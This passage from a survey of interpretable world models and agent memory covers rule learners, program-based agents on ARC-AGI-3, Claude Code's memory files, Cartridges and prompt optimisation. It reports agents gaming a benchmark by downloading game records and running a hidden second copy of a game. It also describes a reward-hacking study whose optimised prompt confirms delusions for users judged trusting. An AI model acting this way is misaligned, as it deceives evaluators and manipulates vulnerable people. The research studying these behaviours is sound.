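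The symbolic agent learned quickly, but the comparison with PPO is weak. The symbolic agent started with predicates, types and templates that people had prepared for it. PPO had no such help, although its network was pretrained. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues say that a logic-based learner should be expected to do better on a grid. They plot a single run and don't compare the system with a learned dynamics network or another rule learner, so their claim that it scales better than methods without lifted rules rests on their analysis of the computation required. The level's rules also stayed the same throughout, so the test shows how quickly the system can complete a model but not how well it revises one after the world changes.

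### Reading 43 rules

The rules drive the agent's behaviour, because the planner uses them to make predictions. An engineer can edit them directly and list exactly which rules an update added or deleted.

Understanding them is harder because the invented predicates have names like p2 and p5. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues interpret several by colouring the grid squares where they apply. They identify p2 as "moving", which appears in the rules for both movement and death, and p5 as "moving into lava". These readings are plausible, but they come from the people who built the system. Cropper and Dumančić mention a stricter standard, proposed by Donald Michie in 1988, that learned rules should measurably improve the performance of a person who is given them. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues do not report testing their rules this way.

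A language model could suggest names. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, gave seven models sets of rules with some of the predicate names removed. All seven found a suitable name for a predicate that meant "coauthors". Three of them named all five predicates in a set of rules about family relationships, but two of the smaller models got none right, and another rewrote most of the rules in one attempt. The researchers also tried two models on 24 predicates from rules about chemical structure, but couldn't tell whether the suggested names made sense and concluded that a chemist would have to decide.

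A good name can also go out of date. Suppose an engineer names a predicate "showing green" when its only condition is a green light, and the learner later adds the guard's latch as a second condition. The name is now wrong, which is worse than having no name. Crespo-Fernández's system probably avoids this problem because it gives each different list of conditions its own predicate, but a person then has to interpret the new predicate.

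Forty-three rules is also a lot for a level that a person could explain in a few sentences, and someone trying to understand one rule may have to look up several layers of definitions. Cropper and Dumančić describe a program, Knorf, that rewrites a learned set of rules to make it shorter, often by half or more. This also helped a learner solve more tasks later. But Knorf changes the invented predicates, so a person who had worked out what the old ones meant might have to start again.

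### Learning the symbols from images

All of this assumes that something has already turned the robot's camera images into facts such as green(D). In Crespo-Fernández's experiment, people designed this encoding by hand. The system in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) instead learns to recognise the symbols, while people supply all the rules.

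The neural part is an encoder, a network that takes an image and assigns each possible fact a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The symbolic part is a complete set of rules for how the facts change from one step to the next. Training adjusts only the encoder. The images have no object labels, and each recorded episode comes with just a few yes-or-no answers, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal.

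The rules can help train the encoder because they also work with degrees of truth. For "A and B", the system multiplies the two degrees. Suppose the encoder gives 0.9 to "the robot is at the door" and 0.8 to "the light is green". If the robot drives forward, the rule predicts "the robot is in the loading bay" with degree 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the next image clearly shows the robot in the bay, training can reduce the error by making the encoder give a higher degree to "the light is green" for the first image. In this way, the encoder can learn what a green light looks like without anyone labelling one.

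The yes-or-no answers work in a similar way. If the encoder gives "the agent is at the goal" degrees of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in three successive images, the degree for "the agent reaches the goal at some point" is

1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.93

and training pushes this towards 1 or 0 to match the answer.

The encoder can also satisfy a rule without reading the scene correctly. One rule is that if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, there must be a wall on its right. An encoder that never detects an agent satisfies this rule because its condition is never met. Andreoni and colleagues therefore let such rules change only the reading of the wall, which is the conclusion, and not the reading of the agent. They also discourage the encoder from outputting values close to 0 or 1 too early in training.

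The system needed both measures to recognise objects reliably. The test games were Ice Slider, a grid game where the agent slides until it hits an obstacle, and Two Rooms, another grid game where it must press a button to open a door and avoid lava. In the hardest version of Two Rooms, the encoder recognised the objects perfectly after training on 3,200 episodes (an F1 score of 1.00) and almost perfectly after 50 (0.98). The score after 3,200 episodes fell to 0.25 without the first measure and to 0.63 without the second. NeSy-MM, an earlier system that received the same rules and answers, scored 0.78.

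The table shows how often the agent reached the goal when it planned with this world model, compared with LeWorldModel, a purely neural one.

| Task | Learned symbols, given rules | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms with a button and a door, no lava | 100% | 37.8% |
| Two Rooms, door opens and closes at every step | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, no more moves than the shortest solution | 100% | 3.6% |

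LeWorldModel had some advantages, including a reward signal at every step and a new observation of the game every five moves. But it had to learn the dynamics from data, while its competitor was given the complete rules. A linear probe could read the objects from LeWorldModel's encoding of a single image just as accurately, but LeWorldModel's errors built up as it predicted further ahead, while the given rules stayed exact.

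The second row is the most relevant to the warehouse. Neither model had trained with a door that opened and closed at every step. Andreoni and colleagues replaced the rules for how the world changes without altering the encoder, and the agent could immediately plan around the new door. The warehouse manager could correct the rule for the loading bay in the same way. But LeWorldModel was not given any information about the change, so the comparison shows the benefit of being able to give a system that information, not how well either system would discover a change itself. Neither system continued learning during these tests.

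A readable label also doesn't guarantee that the encoder has learned the right concept. Andreoni and colleagues warn that if the rules are less complete, the encoder may take "reasoning shortcuts", satisfying the rules with the wrong concepts. If a sign beside the door always lit up with the green light, the fact labelled "green" might depend on the sign instead. The rules would look correct and the plans would work until somebody moved the sign.

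### Noise, hidden causes and the world outside the grid

Both systems assume that the world is deterministic and that the agent can see everything relevant. A single jammed door would make Crespo-Fernández's system delete a correct rule, and errors in perception could do the same. If an encoder gets each fact right 99% of the time and a state contains 50 independent facts, about 40% of states contain at least one error.

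According to Cropper and Dumančić, most logic-based learning systems tolerate some noise by accepting rules that get a few examples wrong, though Metagol, a meta-interpretive learner, needs an extension to do this. But most systems assume that their background facts are correct, which is a serious limitation when those facts come from a camera. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues suggest probabilistic logic and learned predicates as next steps. They also propose having the agent test doubtful rules by creating the conditions in which they apply. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) describes a related approach in which a language model designs problems that test an agent's hypotheses about its rules.

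Hidden causes are harder to handle because Crespo-Fernández's system can define a new predicate only by combining facts it already has. It could define "unlocked" from the light and the latch, but not "has the new controller" if the robot can't observe any difference between the old controller and the new one.

Recognising objects is also unusually easy in these games. In Andreoni's images, each grid square occupies its own 8-by-8-pixel block, and the encoder examines each block separately. A real camera image has no such blocks, and a door may be half hidden behind a forklift. *ExoPredicator* (2025) extends the approach from simple grid games to robot planning. Its robot starts with one or two demonstrations, a few predicates about its own body, such as whether it is holding something, and rules for its own actions. As it works, it learns the other predicates and the rules for how its surroundings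 behave. People still supply the first symbols, but far fewer than a complete description of the world would require.

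## A written rulebook compiled into a program

The rule learner that crossed the lava depended on predicates and templates people had prepared. A language model starts with many more concepts, such as walls, keys, mirrors and fuel, and can write rules about them in sentences or code. Several researchers now let a language model explore an unfamiliar environment, write a program that simulates it, and correct the program when a prediction fails. The model's weights stay frozen, and everything it learns goes into files that a person can open.

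### Games without instructions

Most of this work uses ARC-AGI-3, the collection of puzzle games on which Onoda and colleagues tested WARC. As the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3*, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games are turn-based, and nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine rules from earlier levels. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go" to test reasoning rather than acquired knowledge. They also checked that a million steps of random play would not complete any level after the tutorial.

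The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a baseline from people who were new to the game. For each completed level, the player earns

e = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the human baseline and a is the player's own count. An unfinished level earns nothing, the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. The score for a whole game cannot exceed 100. Suppose a game had three levels, and a player matched the baseline on the first and third but needed 80 actions instead of 40 on the second. The second level earns (40/80)² = 0.25, and the game scores 100 × (1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3) / 6 = 75.

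Only actions sent to the game affect the score. An agent can spend hours writing and running its own simulation without losing points, so the scoring favours agents that work things out in a model before they act.

The foundation has published 25 of the games as an easier demonstration set and keeps others hidden to test how well systems generalise. The scores below come from the public games. Language models released after those games may have been trained on them, so high scores there don't show how a system would do on unseen games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports public and hidden results separately. Its official score on hidden games, 16.53, comes from a contest in which entries ran offline on a single GPU for at most nine hours, so it can't be compared fairly with the scores of agents that use the largest commercial models.

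### From WorldCoder to coding agents

The idea of learning a world model as a program is a little older than these games. In WorldCoder (Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, 2024), a language model wrote a Python program from its experience of an environment, revised the program when it didn't match the recorded experience, and used it for planning.

In May 2026, Rodionov's *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* applied this approach to ARC-AGI-3. The agent, OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, started with nearly empty Python files for the game's rules, drawing the screen and planning moves, and filled them in as it played. One helper program replayed past attempts in the simulation and reported every difference from the real recordings. Another carried out a plan one move at a time and stopped as soon as the real screen differed from the predicted one. A fixed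 script also repeatedly prompted Codex to replace special cases with simpler, shared rules.

With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1 on average. With GPT-5.4, it completed eight and scored 41.3. Results on the same game could differ widely, and GPT-5.4 sometimes did better. Rodionov suspected that the agent often settled too early on a wrong world model and then kept refining it instead of looking for another. He suggested keeping several world models at once.

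Rodionov also found that earlier versions of his test had loopholes. One agent appears to have downloaded a public record of the game it was playing, and another apparently started a second copy of a game to try out moves without having them counted. He blocked both methods and discarded the old results. The second case suggests that a coding agent may not need a world model if it can access the environment's code.

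### How Memento 3 revises its rules

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO 3*, started from Rodionov's published code and put a rulebook in plain language ahead of the program. (This is a different group from the one behind *Continual Learning Exam*.) Their system, Memento 3, keeps three things outside the frozen language model: a complete record of the actions and screens so far, the rulebook, and a Python program that carries out the rulebook's rules. It updates them in a loop:

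1. Observation. The agent takes an action and adds the new screen to the record.
2. Reflection. The language model decides whether to keep everything as it is, change a rule, or repair code that fails to carry out a correct rule.
3. Rule revision. If a rule is wrong, the model rewrites it in the rulebook first.
4. Compilation. The model turns the revised rulebook into a new version of the program.
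5. Verification. The system tests the new version and sends it back for more work if it fails.

In one example, the rulebook described a certain tile as mirroring a badge. The badge then changed in a way that mirroring could not produce. The language model concluded that the tile turned the badge clockwise, and updated the rulebook and the program to match.

A new version of the program must pass two checks before the planner may use it. First, the program starts from the first recorded screen of each attempt, replays the recorded actions, and must correctly predict all 4,096 cells of every screen that followed. Second, the language model reads the program and the rulebook and judges whether the program is faithful to the rulebook.

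Anyone can repeat the first check, replay, and get the same result. The second check relies on the judgment of the model that wrote both the rulebook and the program. If that judgment is wrong, replay won't catch the error, because it tests only the program, which could reproduce the whole history even if the rulebook described something else.

Once a version has passed, a planner searches the program for a short series of moves that leads to the goal. The agent carries them out one at a time and returns to reflection as soon as a prediction is wrong. If the planner finds no route, the language model picks something to investigate, such as an unexplained object. Memento 3 also saves every version of the rulebook and program in Git, a tool for tracking changes to files, so the agent can look up or restore earlier ones.

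### Results on the public games

Using Claude Opus 5, Memento 3 completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games with a mean score of 100.0. It took 7,518 actions, 44% of the human baseline of 17,135. Across games, this share ranged from 20% to 67%. The action count is more informative than the score, because an agent that only matched the human baseline on every level would also score 100.

The rulebook's contribution to this success is harder to determine. On the same public games, Opus 5 scored 59.3 points lower in ARC Prize's standard set-up, where it plays directly and carries notes from move to move. That gap reflects everything Memento 3 adds, including a coding environment, files and a planner, as well as a higher effort setting. The closest rival in the comparison, a later version of Rodionov's agent, scored 99.0 with 8,347 actions, but it used a different language model.

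Zhao and colleagues ran the agent with and without the rulebook on three games, one easy, one medium and one hard. Every run scored 100. Without the rulebook, the agent still wrote, checked and used a program. With it, the agent took 617 actions instead of 677 and 678 working turns instead of 830. At least in these games, the rulebook was useful but not essential, though with only one run per condition, the reductions could partly be luck.

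They also tried the method on the Atari game Pong, which requires constant reaction to a moving ball. The resulting controller beat the built-in opponent 21–0 in each of three test games, without calling the language model during play. The same language model lost heavily when it chose each move directly. Learning took about 9,500 frames of play, compared with 400,000 for EfficientZero, an efficient neural method that also learns a world model. But Claude's training data almost certainly included a great deal about Pong, whereas EfficientZero starts with no information about balls and paddles.

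The rulebook's account of how the ball bounces went through three versions. The first divided the paddle into four bands, none of which returned the ball horizontally. After a hit in the centre sent the ball back horizontally, the agent replaced the bands with a formula, and after further hits it replaced the formula with a different set of bands. Some errors in the predicted screens remained at the end, so the program never passed the exact replay check that the puzzle games required. Zhao and colleagues instead judged it by its replay errors and by whether the controller won. A model can evidently be good enough to act on without being exact, but then somebody has to decide which errors matter.

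### A wall or column 7

Exact replay removes programs that contradict the record. It can't choose between programs that agree with it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a game in which every wall seen so far stands at column 7. The rules "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" then explain the history equally well. In code, the difference could be as small as this:

```
stop if grid[row][col + 1] == WALL
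stop if col + 1 == 7
```

The two programs disagree only when a wall turns up somewhere else, or when column 7 is free. Until then, the evidence doesn't determine which one is right, a problem philosophers of science call underdetermination. More evidence of the same kind doesn't help. If we start out thinking the wall rule is four times as likely as the column rule, and both predict every observation correctly, we should still think so after a thousand pushes.

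Memento 3 therefore prompts the language model to prefer the simpler explanation. In an idealised version, each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability, so a theory that is 10 bits shorter starts out 1,024 times as likely. The language model doesn't count bits. If it did, it might favour the column rule, which is the shorter of the two lines above. Most people choose the wall rule because they know that walls stop things. Claude presumably chooses it for the same reason, but that knowledge is in its weights, where nobody can read it.

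### How a wrong model can survive

An agent that acts on a wrong rule may never collect the evidence against it. Suppose the agent believes that boxes stop at column 7, and the next level has no wall there. The planner finds a longer route in which no box crosses column 7. Every prediction along the way comes true, the agent reaches the goal, and the false rule passes another replay check.

Zhao and colleagues state the condition in terms of two sets. Let E be the situations in which the program wrongly predicts the result of its own chosen action, and R the situations the agent reaches by following the program's plans. The error can stay hidden as long as the two sets have nothing in common:

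E ∩ R = ∅

The warehouse robot could get into the same position after the rewiring. It drives up to the loading-bay door on green, and the door stays shut. If it concludes that the door opens on red, its next attempt will confirm this. If it concludes that the door is out of order, its planner will send it through other doors. It then won't try the door on red, so its model will stay wrong for as long as the other routes work.

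Keeping several models makes this less likely. In the extended version of Memento 3, each model has its own rulebook and program, and all of them must fit the same history. Before each round of planning, the system groups models that lead to the same moves and picks a group at random. It then checks every model against the results. If one model wrongly treats a door as broken and another has it opening on red, the second model's plan will sooner or later send the robot to the door, and the first model will fail its replay check. If the system is equally likely to pick either model's plan each round, the chance that the second model's plan is still untried after five rounds is 1 in 32.

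This only works if at least one of the models is right about the point in question. They all come from the same language model, so they may share a mistake.

The evidence so far comes from one game, *wa30*, which has the highest human action count in the public set. With two models, the game took 597 actions, compared with 899 with one, and results were at least as good on eight of the nine levels. But Rodionov's agent, which keeps a single model, finished the game in 645 actions with a different language model. The 899-action run may have been unlucky, in which case the second model helped less than the comparison suggests.

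### Does the explicit model do the work?

In July 2026 Rodionov tested which parts of his own design were responsible for its success. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a Codex agent, each of which added something to the one before:

- The textual version had to keep a written description of the game.
- The executable version also had to maintain a program that simulated the game, in whatever form it liked.
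- The simplification version received regular prompts to make its description and program simpler and more general.
- The verification version had to use a fixed layout for its program and received tools for exact replay.

Each version played all 25 public games once with each of two language models at two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the mean scores.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
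|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

On its own, requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four rows. Adding the simplification prompts then helped in every row but the first. The verification version always scored highest, beating the textual version by 2 to 13 points, but it used roughly two to three times as much compute. A stronger language model or more reasoning effort usually mattered more than any of these choices.

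Rodionov then repeated the comparison between text and verification with GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model. With the model at maximum effort, the textual version completed every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline and scored 96.0. The verification version scored 98.8, at more than three times the cost. He concluded that a strong enough model doesn't need an explicit, checked program to finish these public games efficiently.

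But his study can't isolate what the program contributes. The textual agents could also run Python, so they may have written small simulations and discarded them. The verification version changed several things at once, so its lead may not come from replay alone. Single runs are also unreliable. In one game, the verification version scored 4.8 with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, but between 47 and 100 in the other three settings.

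In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit from the program. Their system, Schema, also has a language model write a program, check it against the record and plan with it. Using Claude Opus 4.8, it scored 72.9 on the ten public games with the highest human action counts, and 58.8 when they replaced the program with prose. In one level, where the player has to fit pieces together by their connectors, the agent with prose kept going back over the connection rules and took 1,219 actions. The agent with the program could list the possible arrangements and took 279.

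The score fell furthest, to 52.4, when Zeng and colleagues removed the check that stops a plan at the first wrong prediction. Without it, 58% of the agent's actions came after its model had already failed within the same plan. Rodionov's July agents had little chance to show this benefit because none of the prompts mentioned the program for stopping failed plans, which was in the verification version's folder. The two studies' results may therefore be compatible. A program seems to help most when the agent plans with it and stops at the first wrong prediction, and when the language model is too weak to manage without it.

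Another system works without an explicit program. *VISTA* (2026) lets language models work from the games' images and stores visual experience for later retrieval. A research collection of game recordings includes a completed VISTA run for every public game with Claude Opus 5, the model behind Memento 3, but the researchers kept only the successful runs.

The claim that the explicit model accounts for the high scores is therefore too strong for the public games. A textual agent may benefit just as much from a simulation that it writes and throws away, but an explicit model is still worth having because a person can inspect it.

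### What exact replay does to old knowledge

Replay checks guard against a form of catastrophic forgetting in which rewriting a program breaks what it previously got right. When Zeng and colleagues removed the check from Schema, the agent rewrote its program for one game to handle the current level better, and the share of its whole history that the program could reproduce fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. With the check, the final program reproduced 99.6%. The check shows the language model exactly which old observations the new version gets wrong, but unlike experience replay in a neural network, it doesn't train anything.

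The check also changes how the system revises a rule. After 100 successes on green and one failure, the Online Agent still estimated a 0.98 chance that the door would open. Exact replay rejects the rule "the door opens on green" after that single failure. It also rejects "the door opens on red", which contradicts the 100 successes. Only a program that accounts for the change can pass, such as one that keeps the old rule for the period before the controller was replaced and has the door open on red after that.

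But Memento 3's theory assumes a deterministic world whose rules never change, even if the agent discovers them gradually. A random jam would force the program to include an exception for that one attempt. Rodionov's verification version partly addresses this by letting the agent override screen details it can't explain and reporting each override as a warning. A reader can then see which details the model has memorised without explaining them.

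The method also has to keep the entire history, which is easy for a game of a few hundred moves. But a robot that recorded one observation a second would have 31.5 million after a year, and its camera would never produce exactly the same picture twice. The Pong program already failed exact replay, and Pong is far simpler than a warehouse.

### What a person can rely on

Memento 3 does well on the first test of interpretability. Its rulebook is a short text that describes objects, moves and goals, and sometimes lists open questions. In the game *tr87*, the first version of the rulebook listed two competing ideas about how to read the symbols on the screen. Later versions dropped one claim and reversed another, and each change was based on an observation. Someone who has read version 10 can understand version 11 by reading only what changed.

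The program also passes the second test for planned moves, because the planner runs it to choose those moves. If a line of the program makes boxes stop at walls, the plans depend on that line. The rulebook affects behaviour less directly, through the language model's translation of it into code and the model's judgment that the translation is faithful. The rulebook may also leave out details that the code has to specify. Anyone who needs to know what the agent will do should therefore read the code as well.

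The language model, not the planner, chooses which rule to treat as wrong after a failed prediction, which new rule to try, and what to explore when there is no plan. It may explain these choices, but its explanations come from an opaque network, and nothing checks them the way replay checks the program. In the warehouse, the manager could read in the file that the door is now listed as broken, and could predict that the robot will take another route. The file wouldn't show why the robot chose this explanation over the rewired light.

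The manager could correct the rulebook by changing "the door is out of order" to "the door opens on red" and having the system compile it again. Replay would show whether the edit contradicted the record. Zhao and colleagues report no experiment in which a person corrected a rulebook this way, so it is unclear whether the language model would keep the edit or overwrite it.

### How people describe the same games

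*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) recorded people thinking aloud while they played the public games. The collection has 144 completed games by 64 players and 250 published runs by language-model agents, including VISTA, Schema and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The researchers listed 354 rules in the games' code and used a language model to find when each player or agent showed that it had understood one. They checked 100 of these judgments by hand, and 97 were right.

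People often described a rule only roughly. One player said that an enemy followed the player's path, without working out how far behind it stayed, and used this to plan a detour. Rough descriptions like this appeared in half of the human games but in only 14% of the successful runs by VISTA, Schema and a similar system called OPINE-World. One of the agents recorded an enemy's patrol as a list of five row numbers. Exact replay requires this detail because a rough rule can't predict every cell. A rulebook that leaves the detail to the code may be easier for people to use, though nobody has tested this with readers.

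An agent can also play well while leaving little written evidence that it understands the rules. GPT-6 Astra completed 12 of the 25 games in ARC Prize's standard set-up, and its records showed recognition of 78% of the rules it could have met. In a set-up that preserved more of its reasoning between moves, it completed all 25, but its records showed recognition of only 41%. Liu and colleagues caution that it may have understood rules without mentioning them. For Schema, which has to write its rules into a program, the figure was 88% to 89%.

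Some agents also lost rules they had once understood. In the standard set-up, Astra lost 55 of the 221 rules it had recognised (about 25%), compared with about 4% in the Schema runs. The better-performing Astra set-up lost only 3%, so a program isn't the only way to retain a rule. All these comparisons are rough because the systems used different language models and different amounts of their reasoning were published.

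### Testing a model beyond its own history

A replay check asks about the past, and a score shows whether the agent reached its goal. Neither reveals whether the model would be right about situations the agent avoided. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, designed a test for this. The player first explores a small grid world for as long as it likes, with no goal or reward. It then faces one of three tasks in a modified version of that world:

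- It sees a sequence of screens with parts hidden and picks the right content for the last one from six options.
- It plays on while one of the rules changes at some point, and has to report when that happened.
- It has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

The second task is a smaller version of the rewired door problem. An agent with the column rule could also fail the first or third task if the new situation had a wall in a different place. The test requires no access to the model's code or weights, so it works equally well for people, networks and programs.

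Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five language models from 2025, including o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 43 such worlds. To filter out people who weren't trying, they used the 80th-percentile human score on each problem as the human result. By this measure, humans beat every model on all three kinds of task. The models are now well out of date, so we can infer little about current ones from the size of the gap, but the mistakes are still instructive. Claude never restarted the world in 31 of the 43 cases, although restarting is a good way to repeat an experiment, and people did it at least once in every world. In the task with hidden screens, models sometimes noticed that the new observations contradicted the rules they had learned, but still answered according to the old rules.

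Memento 3's replay check would reject a program that ignored such a contradiction. But 17 of the 43 worlds are partly random, so the same action can lead to different results. In those worlds, a program that predicts a single outcome would eventually fail exact replay, even if its author understood every rule.

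## Language-model agents that store what they learn as text

Many agents built on language models store what they learn as sentences to read again later, rather than as a program. A note such as "the loading-bay door opens on red but sometimes jams" cannot reproduce a recorded history exactly, but it is useful to any reader who can allow for exceptions. The drawback is that nothing automatically tests whether the note is true.

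The network's weights stay fixed, so the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* separates this kind of memory from continual learning in the weights. But the whole system can behave differently in its sixth month than in its first, because the network receives different text as input.

### How Claude Code keeps notes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts every session with an empty context. According to Anthropic's documentation, three kinds of file can bring back what it needs to know:

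- CLAUDE.md files hold standing instructions, such as how to run a project's tests. People write them, though Claude can draft one. The main files load in full at the start of a session, and those in subfolders load when Claude works there.
- Auto memory holds notes that Claude writes for itself. It consists of an index and a separate file for each memory. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index load at the start, whichever limit comes first, and Claude opens the other files when it thinks it needs them.
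- Skills hold instructions for particular tasks, such as a procedure with several steps. They load when the user calls for one or when Claude judges it relevant.

Claude saves four types of note: facts about the user, corrections, decisions about the project, and places to find outside information. It skips anything it can work out from the code.

Claude receives all of this as ordinary text in its context, and nothing forces it to obey. If a rule must hold every time, Anthropic advises using a hook. A hook is a command that runs at a fixed point, such as after each edit, regardless of what Claude decides.

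### One lesson from error to correction

Suppose a programmer uses Claude Code to maintain the software that plans the warehouse robots' routes. A lesson about the rewired door might go through five stages:

1. Error. Claude writes a route that sends a robot into the loading bay on green, and the robot stops at a shut door. The programmer explains that the new controller opens the door on red.
2. Note. Claude fixes the route, saves the sentence "doors open on red since the controller was replaced", and adds a line to the index.
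3. Retrieval. A week later, the programmer asks for a route to the cold store. The index loads with the new session, and Claude sees the line about doors and opens the note.
4. Changed action. Claude makes the robot wait for red at the cold store, which is wrong because that door still opens on green.
5. Correction. The programmer opens the note, sees that it doesn't mention which door it applies to, and changes it to "only the loading-bay door opens on red".

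WARC, the dynamics model that learned puzzle games, also applied new rules too broadly, but its mistake was spread over 35 million weights. The programmer can find Claude's mistake by reading one sentence, and the correction takes effect the next time Claude reads the file.

The cycle can also break at any stage. Claude may decide that the lesson isn't worth saving, fail to open the note, or read it but not follow it. If saving, opening, and following the note each work 90% of the time, the lesson changes Claude's action only 73% of the time.

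### What makes a memory readable

Four questions decide how much a person can learn from an agent's memory:

- Is it text or vectors? Reading vectors takes a probe or a similar tool.
- Can anyone follow the retrieval? Claude Code shows a message when Claude saves or recalls memories, and it can log which instruction files load and why. Other systems turn each note into a vector and fetch those closest to the current request. An engineer can log which notes such a system fetched, but the similarity scores give little idea why it missed the right one.
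- Can anyone detach it? If so, the programmer can delete the note about the door and see whether the route changes.
- Does its use show in the agent's reasoning? When Claude opens a separate memory file, the step is visible. But the index is already in the context, so a line from it can affect the route even if Claude never mentions it.

These questions are independent of one another. A memory can be easy to detach and still be unreadable.

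### Cartridges

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, developed a memory of this kind. When a language model reads a document, each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which the model consults as it writes its answer. It stores them in a key-value cache, which grows with the length of the document. For a model with 32 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, a document of 100,000 tokens takes up

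100,000 × 32 × 2 × 1,024 ≈ 6.6 billion numbers

A Cartridge replaces this cache with a much smaller one. Its vectors are free parameters that training adjusts while the model's weights stay frozen, and they don't correspond to particular tokens. With room for 2,500 tokens instead of 100,000, the cache in this example would shrink to 164 million numbers.

Eyuboglu and colleagues first trained Cartridges to predict the document's text. The model could then recite the document perfectly but was bad at answering other questions about it. Their solution, Self-Study, has the model quiz itself about the document to generate practice conversations. Training then adjusts the Cartridge Z until the model answers a question q much as it would with the whole document C in its context:

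F_Z(answer | q) ≈ F(answer | C, q)

If the model gives "red" a probability of 97% after reading the warehouse manual, it should give "red" about 97% when it has the Cartridge instead of the manual.

In tests on documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, Cartridges matched the quality of reading the text in context, used 38.6 times less memory, and let a server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. One test used a Kalamang textbook that was too long for the model's context. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 11.0 points higher on a character-matching measure of translation with a Cartridge trained on the whole book than with the first 130,000 tokens in its context. Users can also load several Cartridges together without training them jointly.

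An engineer can easily detach a Cartridge and record when the system loads it, but nobody can read it to see what it implies about the door. The original document may still be readable, but the Cartridge could have lost or distorted a detail, and people would have to question the model to find out. To correct one sentence, an engineer would have to change the document and train the Cartridge again. A Cartridge also can't move to a new model as a text note can, because its vectors fit the layers of one particular network.

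### Rewriting the prompt instead of the weights

Most notes record a lesson from one event. Prompt optimisation can instead search for instructions that improve a model's average reward over many examples, much as reinforcement learning does with weights. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, used this to study reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward, as Cursor's Composer did with its broken tool calls. Their optimiser, GEPA, works in a loop:

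1. A language model called the executor answers many training examples under an initial set of instructions, the system prompt.
2. A reward function scores the answers.
3. A second language model, the optimiser, reads the examples, answers and scores and proposes a better prompt.
4. GEPA keeps the prompts that score best and repeats the process.

The executor's weights never change, so any new strategy has to enter through the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll tested the method in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards:

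- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the model earned its reward by following the hint.
- Simulated users described delusional beliefs. The model earned its reward by agreeing, but only with users whose records showed that they followed AI advice uncritically.
- The model built chains of linked words and criticised its own work. The grader read the criticism, so admitting a weak link could lower the score.

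When GEPA's prompts caused frequent hacking, they usually described the hack. In the second setting, one prompt told the model to look through the user's record, classify the user as a sceptic or a believer, and then debunk or confirm the belief. Models trained by reinforcement learning to hack at similar rates described their strategy less consistently in their written reasoning, and in this setting they very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently. The comparison somewhat favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose settings where a model can hack without reasoning in words.

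The researchers then had a language model remove the instructions that described the hack. Hacking generally fell, and performance on the measure they cared about rose, because the prompts also contained legitimate advice. Removing only the hack from a model's weights would be much harder.

But in two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. GEPA makes a few large changes to a text, while reinforcement learning makes many small changes to the weights, and some strategies may be hard to put into words. Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap by showing the optimiser answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning, even when they left out that model's reasoning. This could also give engineers a readable approximation of what the trained model had learned. If the prompt still earned less, it would leave out part of the strategy. One commenter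 suggested looking for the missing part by comparing the prompted model's activations with the trained model's.

### What the words leave out

An optimised prompt records only what had to change in the model's behaviour. In an early version of the word-chain test, the executor often left out the self-criticism even before optimisation, so a prompt didn't need to tell it to hide its mistakes. Biddulph and Carroll had to demand self-criticism more forcefully before they could study how the model learned to avoid it. Similarly, if Claude already assumes that doors open on green, no note will mention it, and someone reading the notes would miss Claude's most important assumption about doors.

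Words can also have effects that a reader wouldn't expect. Even without the description of the hack, the remaining text sometimes still caused some hacking. One leftover instruction, to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", tended to make the model confirm users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could spot such remnants. That is plausible for a single prompt, but less so for hundreds of notes that change every day.

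A note's effect on an agent's behavior depends on the frozen network that reads it, so replacing the network can change the effect even when the text stays the same. A person who understood what a memory file did before the update can then be wrong about what it does now. This is one reason Claude Code's audit of instruction files checks for instructions written for older models.

### Wrong, conflicting and ignored notes

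Claude Code keeps memory files until someone deletes them, but it deletes old session transcripts after a set period, so a note can outlast the transcript that supports it. If Claude misunderstood the programmer, a later reader may find only the mistaken note and its date.

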